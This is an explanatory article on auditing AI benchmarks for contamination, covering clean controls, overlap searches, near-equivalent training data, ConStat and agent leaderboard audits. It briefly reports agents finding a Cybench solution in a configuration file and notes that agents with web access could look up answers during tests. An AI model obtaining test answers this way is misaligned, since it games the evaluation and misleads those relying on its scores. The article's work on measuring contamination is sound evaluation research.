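# Auditing AI benchmarks for contamination: clean controls and what an uncontaminated benchmark must show

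## What contamination does to a score and what a clean control is for

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to measure some ability of an AI model, such as arithmetic or programming. Each question or task is an item, and the score is usually the share of items the model gets right. Developers, buyers and governments use scores to rank and choose models, which makes sense only if a score predicts how the model will do on questions outside the test. A score is contaminated to the extent that it depends on the model having seen the test material before. A model that has seen a question with its answer may get that question right without being any better at similar ones.

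*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two things a score might represent. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the items in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Contamination can raise benchmark accuracy while generalized accuracy stays about the same.

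Test material usually reaches models through ordinary training or use. Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the web, where many benchmarks are posted with their answers. A model working as an agent that can search the internet or open files can also find answers during the test, even if the benchmark is newer than the model. Evaluators at NIST found that agents had discovered a solution to one of the hacking challenges in the benchmark Cybench in a configuration file, where it had been included by accident. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) concludes that this kind of contamination is specific to a particular run, so nobody can rule it out when the benchmark is released.

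### Exposure and its effect

Researchers define "contamination" differently. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, count any leak that gives a signal for the correct answer to at least one item. They exclude training on similar tasks and, in general, test questions that leak without their answers. *FictionalQA* (2025) counts a leak only if it inflates performance. A model that trained on the answers but gained nothing from them is therefore contaminated only under the first definition.

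Exposure means that test material, or something carrying its answers, reached the model in training or during the test. The exposure effect is how much that changed the score, and it can be zero. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) treats this distinction as central because an item can be in the training data and change nothing, while a small leaked association can change answers without leaving any obvious matching text.

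Contamination can leave a score unchanged. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch on text that included 4 to 144 copies of benchmark questions. They measured training length in multiples of the "Chinchilla" amount, a rule of thumb of roughly 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per model parameter. In a model with 124 million parameters, 12 copies of each question raised accuracy on those questions by 18 percentage points when training ran to twice the Chinchilla amount. At fifteen times the Chinchilla amount, the model had forgotten the questions, and the same 12 copies made no measurable difference.

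Bordt and colleagues found something similar in a larger model, OLMo-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. They took a partly trained copy and trained it on four benchmarks, four times each. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. They then resumed ordinary training for 13% of the remaining training time, and 87% of the gain disappeared.

Models don't always forget leaked items completely, though. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment in another training run and also found a lot of forgetting, but the effect of 144 copies was still statistically detectable at the end of training. Without a long stretch of fresh text afterwards, even a few copies can raise a score substantially. In the largest model that Bordt and colleagues trained from scratch, with 1.6 billion parameters and the Chinchilla amount of text, four copies raised accuracy from 52% to 68%. The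 number of leaked items therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much contamination has inflated a score.

### The score as a mixture

Suppose a model answers a fraction f of the items from memory and works out the rest. Its score is then

score = f × (accuracy on memorised items) + (1 − f) × (accuracy otherwise)

If a model has memorised a fraction f = 0.2 of a benchmark's items, and answers 95% of those and 60% of the others correctly, its score is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.67. If the memorised items are no easier or harder than the rest, the model would have scored 0.60 without exposure, so exposure raised its score by seven percentage points.

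A reader who sees only a score of 0.67 has one equation and three unknowns. The model may have memorised nothing and have an accuracy of 67%, or it may have memorised half the test and have an accuracy of 39% on the other half. The reader can't tell these cases apart from the score alone.

Knowing f isn't enough, because the exposure effect also depends on how hard the memorised items are. Suppose the memorised fifth of the test consists of easy questions, which the model would have got right 80% of the time without having seen them. The score without exposure is then 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.64, and the exposure effect shrinks from seven points to three. An auditor needs the accuracy the model would have had on those same items if it had never seen them, but that model doesn't exist by the time of the audit.

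*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) applies the same mixture to anything an auditor might observe about an item, not only whether the answer is right. If the model behaves identically on seen and unseen items, no test of that behaviour can beat guessing. And if the auditor has no fixed reference for how the model behaves on unseen items, any result can pass as clean. A clean control provides that reference through a comparison that shows what the score would be without exposure.

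### Four kinds of clean control

The most direct control is a model that never saw the items. Singh built an unusually pure version of this control with 2,048 small programming tasks. Each task depended on an arbitrary fact (which of four values a private registry assigns to a key), so a model could not work out the answer by reasoning. For each of two models and two programming settings, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of added weights), one on the facts behind half of the tasks and the other on the facts behind the rest. Every task therefore had one version of the model trained on its fact and one that wasn't.

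The versions without the fact scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four values. Exposure raised accuracy by between 3.2 and 10.7 points. The largest gain was from 25.0% to 35.7%, so if a remembered fact always leads to a right answer, f is about 0.14 by the mixture formula. That share is modest, given that each fact had appeared 64 times in the adapter's training.

Outsiders can't train an uncontaminated copy of a commercial model, so they have to use a different model as the clean control. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) points out that newer models are both more capable and more exposed to contamination, so a score gap between a newer model and an older control reflects both differences.

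An auditor can instead keep the model and change the items, using a matched unseen set of new items that resemble the benchmark's but that the model cannot have been trained on. The best-known example is GSM1k, a set of new school arithmetic problems in the style of the public benchmark GSM8K. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) reports that some model families' scores dropped by up to 8% on the new problems, while others' hardly dropped at all. NIST is now setting up a standing version of this test. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a sealed environment for testing volunteers' models on unseen data.

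This control fails when the new items differ from the old ones in something besides exposure, such as difficulty or subject. Carefully rewording the same questions doesn't remove the problem. Opoku and Banahene cite a reanalysis by Xiao and Cheng in which models with no exposure to HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, scored about 21 points differently on its original and reworded versions. That gap is bigger than many leaks would produce. To measure how large a gap rewording creates by itself, Opoku and Banahene reword a bank of private questions in the same way.

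A third approach compares a model's performance on intact questions with its performance on damaged copies. Removing information from a question shouldn't help a model that has to work out the answer, but a model that has memorized the item may need only a cue. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) uses this idea in an audit where one model call passes the question, intact or with noise, to other calls that answer it. The paper argues that, without contamination, the noisy versions should not systematically outperform the clean baseline. The control fails if the noisy condition improves performance for an unrelated reason, such as pooling several attempts at the answer.

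The last control is the part of the benchmark not known to overlap with the training data. Developers who can search that data for test items split the benchmark into "clean" and "dirty" questions and compare the scores. Bordt and colleagues report that Meta, using this method for Llama 3, estimated gains from contamination of up to 8 points on PiQA and 14 on HellaSwag, while OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect on GPT-4's results. Differences in difficulty can confound this comparison too. Easy items are more likely to recur online, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes, so a model could score higher on the dirty questions even if memorization gave it no help.

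### Counting flips

The twin model and the damaged questions each let the auditor compare results for the same item under both conditions. This paired comparison is much more sensitive than comparing two averages. The auditor ignores items with the same result in both conditions and counts how many changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

The counts in this hypothetical audit come from a worked example in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), which compares two ways of generating formal specifications. A model answers 20 questions twice, first with the questions intact and then with them damaged. It gets 7 right both times and 4 wrong both times. Eight answers go from wrong to right under damage, and one goes from right to wrong. The score rises from 8 out of 20 to 15 out of 20, a gain of 35 percentage points, even though damaging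 the questions should lower it.

To check whether this split could be luck, suppose the damage made no difference. Each of the nine flips would then be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Of the 2⁹ = 512 equally likely outcomes, nine have exactly eight flips in favour of the damaged questions and one has all nine, so the probability of a split at least this lopsided in that direction is 10/512, or about 0.0195. Counting equally lopsided splits in the other direction doubles this to 0.039. For a six-to-three split, the same calculation gives 0.51, so chance alone would often produce a split at least that uneven.

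This is the exact sign test, also called McNemar's exact test when the outcomes are right and wrong. Pairing helps because it controls for how hard each item is, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) explains. If the 8 and the 15 had come from two unrelated sets of 20 questions, Fisher's exact test, the standard exact test for unpaired counts, would give a p-value of 0.054 instead of 0.039. A quicker approximation is accurate enough when there are many flips, and the software library *evalci* (2026) switches to one at 25 flips.

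Each item counts once, even though models often answer the same question differently on different tries. Shihab and colleagues warn that repeated answers to one item are not independent evidence, and that treating them as if they were makes the audit look bigger than it is. Averaging the tries within each item first is fine, and Singh does so with 16 tries per task. A lopsided split makes luck an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out any others, including a control that was bad to begin with. An even split among a handful of flips may only mean that the audit was too small to detect anything.

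### What an auditor can see

An auditor's access to the model determines which of these comparisons they can run. With black-box access, the auditor can only send questions and read the answers. This is enough for comparisons that use matched unseen sets or damaged questions.

With gray-box access, an auditor can also see token probabilities, the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next piece of text. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) describes several detectors that use them. One of these, Min-K%, examines the least probable tokens in a passage. It assumes that a passage the model has trained on should contain few tokens with very low probability.

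Full access to a model means access to its weights and training data. It allows overlap searches, twin models and probes of the model's internal states, but for the leading commercial models, only the developer has it. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncovering the Tells* that the interfaces to those models now expose little or no probability data, so most outside auditors can examine only the models' answers.

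Lau and colleagues devised an audit that needs only the model's next token. They have the model predict each token twice, once from the preceding text alone and once with extracts from similar documents placed in front, and count how many predictions change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On a patent text from the training data of a small open model, the extra context corrected 2 predictions and made 11 wrong, presumably because it disturbed a memorised sequence. On a patent text from 2025, which the model could not have seen, it corrected 10 and made 1 wrong.

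Across 11 open models with public training data, the method distinguished seen from unseen datasets with an average accuracy of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best gray-box method in the comparison reached 0.96, and Min-K% only 0.60. But the unseen datasets were all newer than the models, and newer text can differ from older text in ways unrelated to exposure, as Lau and colleagues acknowledge. They also tried the method on commercial models but call those results mainly exploratory.

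## The view that a benchmark is clean when its items never reached training

Contamination starts with exposure to test items, so by one standard a benchmark is clean for a given model if its items never entered the model's training data. Auditors check this by searching that data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) argues that developers should publish how much of a test set their training data contains. Researchers without access to the data have to estimate the overlap, for instance by giving the model the start of a test item and checking whether it supplies the rest.

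If a benchmark's items were never in the training data, training cannot have taught the model to recite them. Judging by provenance therefore has a clear advantage over inference from a model's answers, because auditors don't have to argue about whether new questions are as hard as the old ones or what an odd pattern of answers means. However, Bordt and colleagues found that models can forget what they were exposed to, so some benchmarks will fail this standard even though exposure did not inflate any scores.

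The other argument for provenance is that statistical detectors, which infer exposure from a model's behaviour, are unreliable. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on Arabic translations of test items from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Accuracy on the English originals rose in all four models as the share of translated items grew from none to all. Mistral-7B gained the most, from 57.7% to 69.0%, and a Qwen model gained the least, from 55.3% to 58.1%.

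The detectors mostly missed this exposure. Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K%, scored between 0.33 and 0.44 at telling exposed from unexposed MMLU items, where 0.5 is chance, so an auditor relying on it would have cleared all four models on MMLU. Another probe shuffled the answer options and checked for traces of their original positions. It gave a strong signal in a Llama model but no consistent one in the other three. The exposure was deliberate and heavy, so the experiment doesn't show how often translated leaks happen in practice.

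### How a search for overlap works

In an overlap search, the developer splits the test items and training documents into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens, and looks for matches between them. The choice of n is a compromise because short runs such as "which of the following" appear in many unrelated texts, while long runs miss copies with small edits. The developer also sets a threshold for how much overlap counts as a match. Before training, they can delete the matching documents. After training, they can only mark the matching items as dirty and score the rest, the clean subset, separately.

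Suppose a test item is 60 tokens long and someone has posted a lightly edited copy of it. The item contains 41 overlapping runs of 20 tokens. If the copy differs only in the 30th token, 21 of the 41 runs still match. That is an overlap of 51%, so a filter with a 40% threshold catches it. If the copy differs in the 20th and 40th tokens instead, only one run matches. The overlap is then about 2%, and the filter misses the copy.

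For its 2020 report on GPT-3, OpenAI used 13-grams to search for overlap with the training data, then compared scores on whole benchmarks with scores on their clean subsets. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) notes that this search flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks. When so few clean items remain, their average score is a noisy estimate. A match also doesn't prove that an answer leaked. In a reading test, for example, the passage may come from a widely copied article even though the question about it is new.

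Easy items are more likely to recur online, so the clean subset can also be harder than the rest. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, where the easier problems were more likely to have an equivalent in a model's training data. If the copied items were harder than average, the clean subset would be easier than the rest, which could hide a real effect of contamination.

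### What laboratories do now

The November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's report on how it trained and tested the model, describes how the company filtered its training data for benchmark items. Anthropic removed documents that contained five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, and documents with more than 40% overlap in 20-grams with any benchmark. It also removed documents containing canary strings, arbitrary sequences of characters that benchmark authors add to their files so that developers can find and exclude them. Staff then searched the remaining text for fragments of the benchmarks.

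Some questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, still reached the training data. One asks for m + n, where m/n is a probability in lowest terms. The model made a mistake in its working and arrived at 27,903/32,768, which would make the answer 60,671, but it wrote the correct answer, 237. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation. Its investigation found that rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers had all stayed in the training data.

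Canary strings only work if developers filter on them. *reasons to care about canary strings* reports that both Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro can reproduce one, and that Google filters out benchmark material by other methods. A model that can reproduce a canary has probably trained on some document that contains it. But blog posts about AI evaluations also contain the strings, so reproducing one doesn't show that the model saw any test items.

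Most developers disclose less than Anthropic did. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the reports on nine models, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5, and found that every method the developers named works by matching text literally, using n-grams of length 10 to 20. Google mentions a semantic filter for Gemini 2.5, which compares meaning, but doesn't explain how it works.

Anthropic has since used a newer kind of clean subset to check how Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, did on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. *Benchmark Contamination* describes how a Claude model compared each fix with the official one and gave it a memorisation score between 0 and 1. Anthropic then rescored the benchmark at several cut-offs for that score. The results held up at all of them, according to *Section 6*, a summary of the system card's chapter on capabilities. Anthropic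 left out another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it couldn't resolve its concerns about contamination.

This method is a detector, because it judges the model's answers instead of searching the training data. It may also select items by difficulty, because when a bug has one short, obvious fix, a model's solution will look like the official one whether or not the model has seen it before.

### Private and newly written tests

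Benchmark authors can also try to keep test items out of training data, for example by keeping them private and having a trusted third party run the tests. Al-Lawati and colleagues object that this makes independent checking harder, and argue that even restricted benchmarks can reach training data indirectly, such as when developers train one model on the outputs of another. Training on such outputs is ordinary practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists synthetic data from other models among the training sources. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the questions to the company that will train its successor, so the set stays private only if that company doesn't use them.

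Another way to keep benchmark items out of training is to use items written after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.7 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), against 69.3 for the previous model. The exam opened on March 21, 2026, after Opus 4.8's cutoff, and *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) concludes that this timing rules out contamination.

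The date rules out training on copies of those problems, provided that the stated cutoff covers every stage of training and nobody leaked the exam early, but the model may still have trained on older problems that use the same idea. The date also gives no assurance for models with later cutoffs. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so the same exam could be in its training data. Developers can keep writing new items, but Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of work and makes progress hard to track, because later models face different questions.

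Al-Lawati and colleagues would prefer to publish benchmarks in a form that models can answer but can't learn from. Benchmark authors would run each question through a chosen model and release some of the internal values it computes, without the text. The model can generate an answer from these values, but standard training needs the text. Evaluators would have to translate the values for every other model, and a poor translation could lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability.

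### Near-equivalents that filters miss

Literal matching can miss reworded test items. In 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that rephrased test items pass n-gram filters, and that training on them still raises scores on the originals. The Arabic items that Abbas and colleagues used would pass too, since an Arabic translation shares almost no n-grams with the English text.

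Spiesberger and colleagues investigated how much near-equivalent material a real training set contains. They call training on such material soft contamination. They searched about 260 gigabytes of the public training data for Olmo 3, an open model. This included a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the data from the later training stages. An embedding model converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each test item, the researchers took the training texts with the most similar numbers and had a language model judge which were equivalents.

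They counted a training text as equivalent to a test item if learning to solve the text would be enough to solve the item. For example, one item in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, asks for the maximum difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any substring of a binary string. The matching training text asks for the maximum sum of any contiguous part of a list of integers. The wording is quite different, but the same algorithm solves both if each 0 in the string counts as 1 and each 1 as −1.

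By this definition, every MBPP item and 76% of the CodeForces problems had at least one equivalent in the data, which the Olmo team had already filtered for benchmark material. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several laboratories' published filters on the matching pairs, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of them. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. A comparison with 190 hand-labelled examples showed that the language model missed equivalents more often than it falsely identified them.

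The search also found exact copies. One of Olmo 3's later training sets contained at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported a score. The team has since fixed the error.

To measure what near-equivalents do to scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on material matching half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark to see how far any gain spread. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

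| Benchmark and training material | Trained half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, near-equivalents (retold stories) | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic, no fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, near-equivalents (paraphrases) | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
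| MBPP, no fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, near-equivalents | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that require several steps of reasoning, training on near-equivalents of the test items raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves. On ZebraLogic, near-equivalents had almost no effect, and a more heavily altered version lowered accuracy by over 8 points. On MBPP, exact copies mainly helped with the copied items, while near-equivalents helped with both halves and with HumanEval, a related benchmark. Training on texts that were similar but not equivalent to the test items made little difference on MuSR or MBPP, so exposure to the same topics doesn't explain the gains.

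Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for gains that extend to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks. MuSR seems to be the clearest case, but the evidence that its gain didn't extend to a related benchmark is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the related benchmark, where random guessing would score about 24%, so that test may have been too hard for an improvement to show.

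They also ran a smaller-dose experiment on Olmo 3 and two Qwen models. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with near-equivalents of half the MuSR items, four for each item. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than versions trained only on the ordinary examples.

Spiesberger and colleagues call this dose natural because they estimate that each MBPP item has about four equivalents per 10,000 training examples. That is debatable, because they found no equivalents of MuSR items in the Olmo 3 data they searched, and the ones they added made up 5% of the fine-tuning set. In Olmo 3, part of the gap also arose because the clean version fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten.

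Still, the result matters for private benchmarks, because scores rose on the other half of MuSR even though the fine-tuning data contained no version of its items. Even if every item in a benchmark is kept secret, scores can rise because developers have trained on questions of the same kind.

### Contamination or learning?

It isn't obvious that near-equivalents should count as contamination. People learn to program by doing exercises much like those in MBPP. One MBPP item matched a training exercise that asks for a function to pick out the even numbers in a list, which could appear in any beginners' course. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the study, acknowledges that such equivalents can arise without any leak of test data when people independently invent similar exercises. Palavalli and colleagues exclude training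 on similar tasks from their definition of contamination.

Spiesberger and colleagues consider a broader version of this objection, that developers may be trying to cover all common tasks in training so that users rarely ask for anything unfamiliar. If the resulting models are useful, it may not matter in practice that they generalise only to close variants of what they have seen. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this aim as valid but say developers should then openly state that they no longer keep training and test material separate. They also doubt that filling in the gaps between known examples is equivalent to handling new kinds of problems. Their claim is that benchmark scores mix these two abilities, not that the progress shown by benchmarks is illusory.

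Much of the disagreement arises because people use the score for different purposes. An employer who wants a model to write short, standard Python functions can be satisfied with one that learned from thousands of similar exercises. But those exercises make the score misleading for a researcher who takes it as evidence that the model can solve unfamiliar problems. It helps to know how far the gain extends to other benchmarks. Training on near-equivalents of MBPP items raised accuracy on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like learning to program than learning one test. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting each main benchmark alongside a related one on which the model already scores well above chance.

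No large training set could exclude every equivalent of a beginners' programming exercise, and a model trained without them would probably be worse at programming. A provenance standard can more reasonably require developers to exclude copies, rewordings and translations of particular items. A claim that a benchmark is clean of other equivalents means little unless the developer explains what counted as one.

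### A provenance card for agent benchmarks

Searching the training data also can't rule out leaks during the test. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, included those leaks when they audited nine configurations from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents. Each configuration pairs a benchmark with one or more agent programs. The audit, published in October 2026, records the findings for each on a card that covers three routes:

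- **Training exposure:** whether tasks and solutions were public, whether someone could connect the two, and whether they were available before the model's training ended.
- **Retrieval:** whether the agent could look up the material during the test.
- **Pipeline leakage:** whether the testing software itself put answers or other hidden information into the prompts, examples or grading inputs.

The auditors rated a route open if they found all the conditions for a leak or a confirmed incident, and partial if they found evidence for only some of the conditions. They rated it closed only if they had complete evidence against a leak. If they had no evidence either way, they rated it unknown, so missing evidence never counted as clean. None of the 27 ratings was closed:

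| Route | Open | Partial | Closed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training exposure | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pipeline leakage | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

These ratings describe opportunities for contamination. The auditors confirmed actual incidents in four configurations, and all four were pipeline leaks. Three of the leaks, in AssistantBench, SciCode and the airline part of TAU-bench, affected the current version of the software, and the fourth, in USACO, affected an older one. The auditors confirmed no incidents of retrieval in the configurations they audited. For GAIA, they knew of 29 visits to sites hosting copies of the benchmark, but a different agent program had made them, so they left that entry unresolved.

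They also tested how easy it is to find answers to SWE-bench tasks online. They ran 40 web searches for 20 tasks, and 35 of the searches returned a page about the right task in the top ten results. Seven led directly to the solution and another 23 to part of it. An agent with web access could therefore find such answers, but this test doesn't show that any agent did.

There were no closed ratings, partly because the rule is so strict. All nine configurations were rated partial on training exposure because the auditors couldn't establish for any of them whether the material was available before the models' training ended. They found no documented cutoff for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model they used elsewhere in the study. The ratings also involved a good deal of judgement. Two of the researchers coded the evidence independently and agreed on 90 of 117 questions, but on only four of the nine about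 whether an incident had occurred. They settled the rest by review. Developers and leaderboard operators could resolve many of the open questions by publishing training dates and complete records of each test run.

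## The view that a benchmark is clean when unseen items of the same kind give the same score

On this view, a benchmark is clean for a given model if the model does just as well on new items of the same kind. Auditors can check this using only the model's answers. The comparison is useful because most people who read a score only want to know whether it is inflated, and finding test items in the training data doesn't show how much they raised it.

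Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) defend this standard in *ConStat*. They define contamination as inflated performance that doesn't carry over to similar tests, whatever its cause. They argue that training sets drawn from the whole internet probably contain examples of almost every task, so it is unclear what counts as exposure. Searching the training data for test items also misses inflation that involves no leak. For example, a developer who trains many versions of a model and releases the one with the best benchmark score has partly selected for luck on those particular items.

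This standard is also harder to cheat. A developer can reword copied items so that a search misses them, but can pass a test on unseen items only by building a model that does well on them.

### How ConStat estimates inflation

Comparing scores on old and new items directly works only if the two sets are equally hard. ConStat, a statistical test by Dekoninck and colleagues, accounts for a difference in difficulty by using other models' scores on both sets. The auditor chooses a reference benchmark similar to the one being audited and a group of reference models from reputable developers. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 models, plus a hypothetical one that guesses at random.

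The reference models' scores show which result on the original benchmark normally goes with a given result on the reference benchmark. ConStat ranks the scores on each test separately and pairs those with the same rank, so the third-lowest score on one test goes with the third-lowest on the other. It then fits a smooth curve, H, through the pairs. The estimated inflation, δ, is the amount by which the audited model beats the curve:

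δ = (score on the original benchmark) − H(score on the reference benchmark)

For example, a model might score 72% on the original benchmark and 60% on the reference benchmark. According to the curve, a model that scores 60% on the reference benchmark normally scores 37% on the original, so the estimated inflation is 72 − 37 = 35 percentage points. Subtracting 60 from 72 would give 12 points and underestimate the inflation, because the reference benchmark is much easier. A second model also scores 72% on the original, but its expected score is 68%, so its estimated inflation is 4 points.

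The gap could still be due to chance in which questions and reference models the auditor used. To check, ConStat uses bootstrapping: it redraws both at random many times, allowing repeats, and recalculates δ each time. This gives a margin of error and a p-value for the hypothesis that the model's score isn't inflated. The p-value is 0.01% for the first model and 30% for the second, so the second model's four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

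Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on models they had deliberately contaminated. They fine-tuned two small models in 70 different ways on benchmark items or rewordings of them, and excluded nine runs because training had become unstable. With newly generated questions as the reference benchmark, ConStat flagged 98% of the remaining 61 models. The best rival detector flagged 71%, even though the researchers had tuned it on unexposed items that an outside auditor wouldn't have.

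Each of these models had trained on only half of a benchmark, so the gap between its scores on the two halves directly measured the inflation. ConStat's estimates correlated closely with this gap (r² = 0.94). The score of the one model that ConStat missed was inflated by about 5 points.

Dekoninck and colleagues audited models from 2023 and 2024 and estimated that Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K was about 8 points too high and Llama 3 70B's score on ARC, a set of school science questions, about 7 points too high. Another of their results shows how the correction can fail. When they used MathQA, a different mathematics benchmark, as the reference, the GSM8K score of Microsoft's small model Phi-2 seemed to be inflated by 36 points.

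Dekoninck and colleagues doubt that contamination caused this. In their setup, models could write out their working on GSM8K but had to answer MathQA questions immediately with a single token, and Microsoft had trained Phi-2 with a focus on reasoning. The curve can correct for one test being harder for every model, but not for a test suiting some models better than others.

ConStat also measures inflation only relative to the reference models. If exposure had added eight points to every model's score, the curve would include those points and δ would be zero. Dekoninck and colleagues reply, correctly, that relative scores are enough for choosing between models, but a buyer who needs to know how often a model will be right needs the absolute score.

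### GSM1k and later twin benchmarks

Auditors can avoid the correction if they match the new items closely enough to the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) attempted this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They showed annotators three GSM8K problems with the same number of steps and asked for a new problem with that number. They used no language models, to keep out model-written text.

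Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues dropped any problem where the two answers differed. This check and a quality review cut the set from 2,108 problems to 1,375. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, and earlier work had found that models struggle with large numbers. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the 1,205 problems whose answers were closest in size to GSM8K's.

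They checked the match in three ways:

- Annotators looked at four GSM8K problems and one new one, and picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Over 1,205 attempts, guessing alone would do at least that well about 6% of the time.
- Another group solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.4 of the new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which Zhang and colleagues chose because their training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

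Accuracy fell by up to 8% from GSM8K to the new problems in GSM1k. Nearly all versions of Phi and Mistral did worse on the new problems, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved over half of the new problems, so it could do some of the arithmetic.

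Exposure explains only part of these gaps. Models that gave the GSM8K test text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, which suggests some memorisation, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Llemma, an open mathematics model, showed almost no gap even though its developers had found a few GSM8K problems in its training data.

Math-Shepherd, a model built on Mistral, had one of the largest gaps but gave the test text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model used to grade its reasoning steps during training passed on information about the right solutions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the GSM1k results don't separate contamination from all other possible causes. This uncertainty matters less under the performance standard, which counts a score as inflated whatever the cause.

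In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) wrote new questions to match part of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Some of the 20 models scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. GPT-4 scored 11 points higher, although the GPT family had shown little sign of inflated scores on GSM8K. Passing this test on one benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model will pass it on another.

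Haimes and colleagues argue that only some form of gaming can explain a significant gap, because their twin passed four tests of similarity. That claim is too strong, because their test of difficulty could easily have missed a difference of several points. It used three models older than TruthfulQA, and for two of them the margin of error was 7 to 8 points.

More recent comparisons have found less inflation. *GIM* (2026) compared 47 model configurations on the public and private parts of a new benchmark that combines several kinds of thinking. The two sets of ability estimates correlated at about 0.97, and no model did conspicuously better on the public part. However, the public questions were new, so they had had little time to enter training data.

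FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, offers a more direct test because OpenAI paid for it and has access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, withholds the rest. In Tier 4, the hardest part, OpenAI had access to 28 problems and Epoch withheld 20. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 accessible problems and 10 of the 20 withheld ones, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports no evidence of overfitting.

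The next model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved 25% of the accessible Tier 4 problems and 55% of the withheld ones, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the accessible problems and 42% of the withheld ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

These results don't completely rule out inflation, because the two parts of Tier 4 may not be equally hard. If they were equally hard, a split at least as uneven as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur only about 3% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. If the withheld problems are easier, that could hide an advantage on the others. In addition, 42% of the problems contained errors that Epoch AI addressed in a June 2026 update.

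### What makes a control set valid

In *Excess Separability*, Florian Braun requires a control set to be exchangeable with the set it is compared to. If there is no contamination, someone who sees only an item's text should do no better than chance at guessing which set it came from. Braun wrote this requirement for a detector that examines a model's internal activations, but it matters for scores too, because a difference between the texts may also make one set harder.

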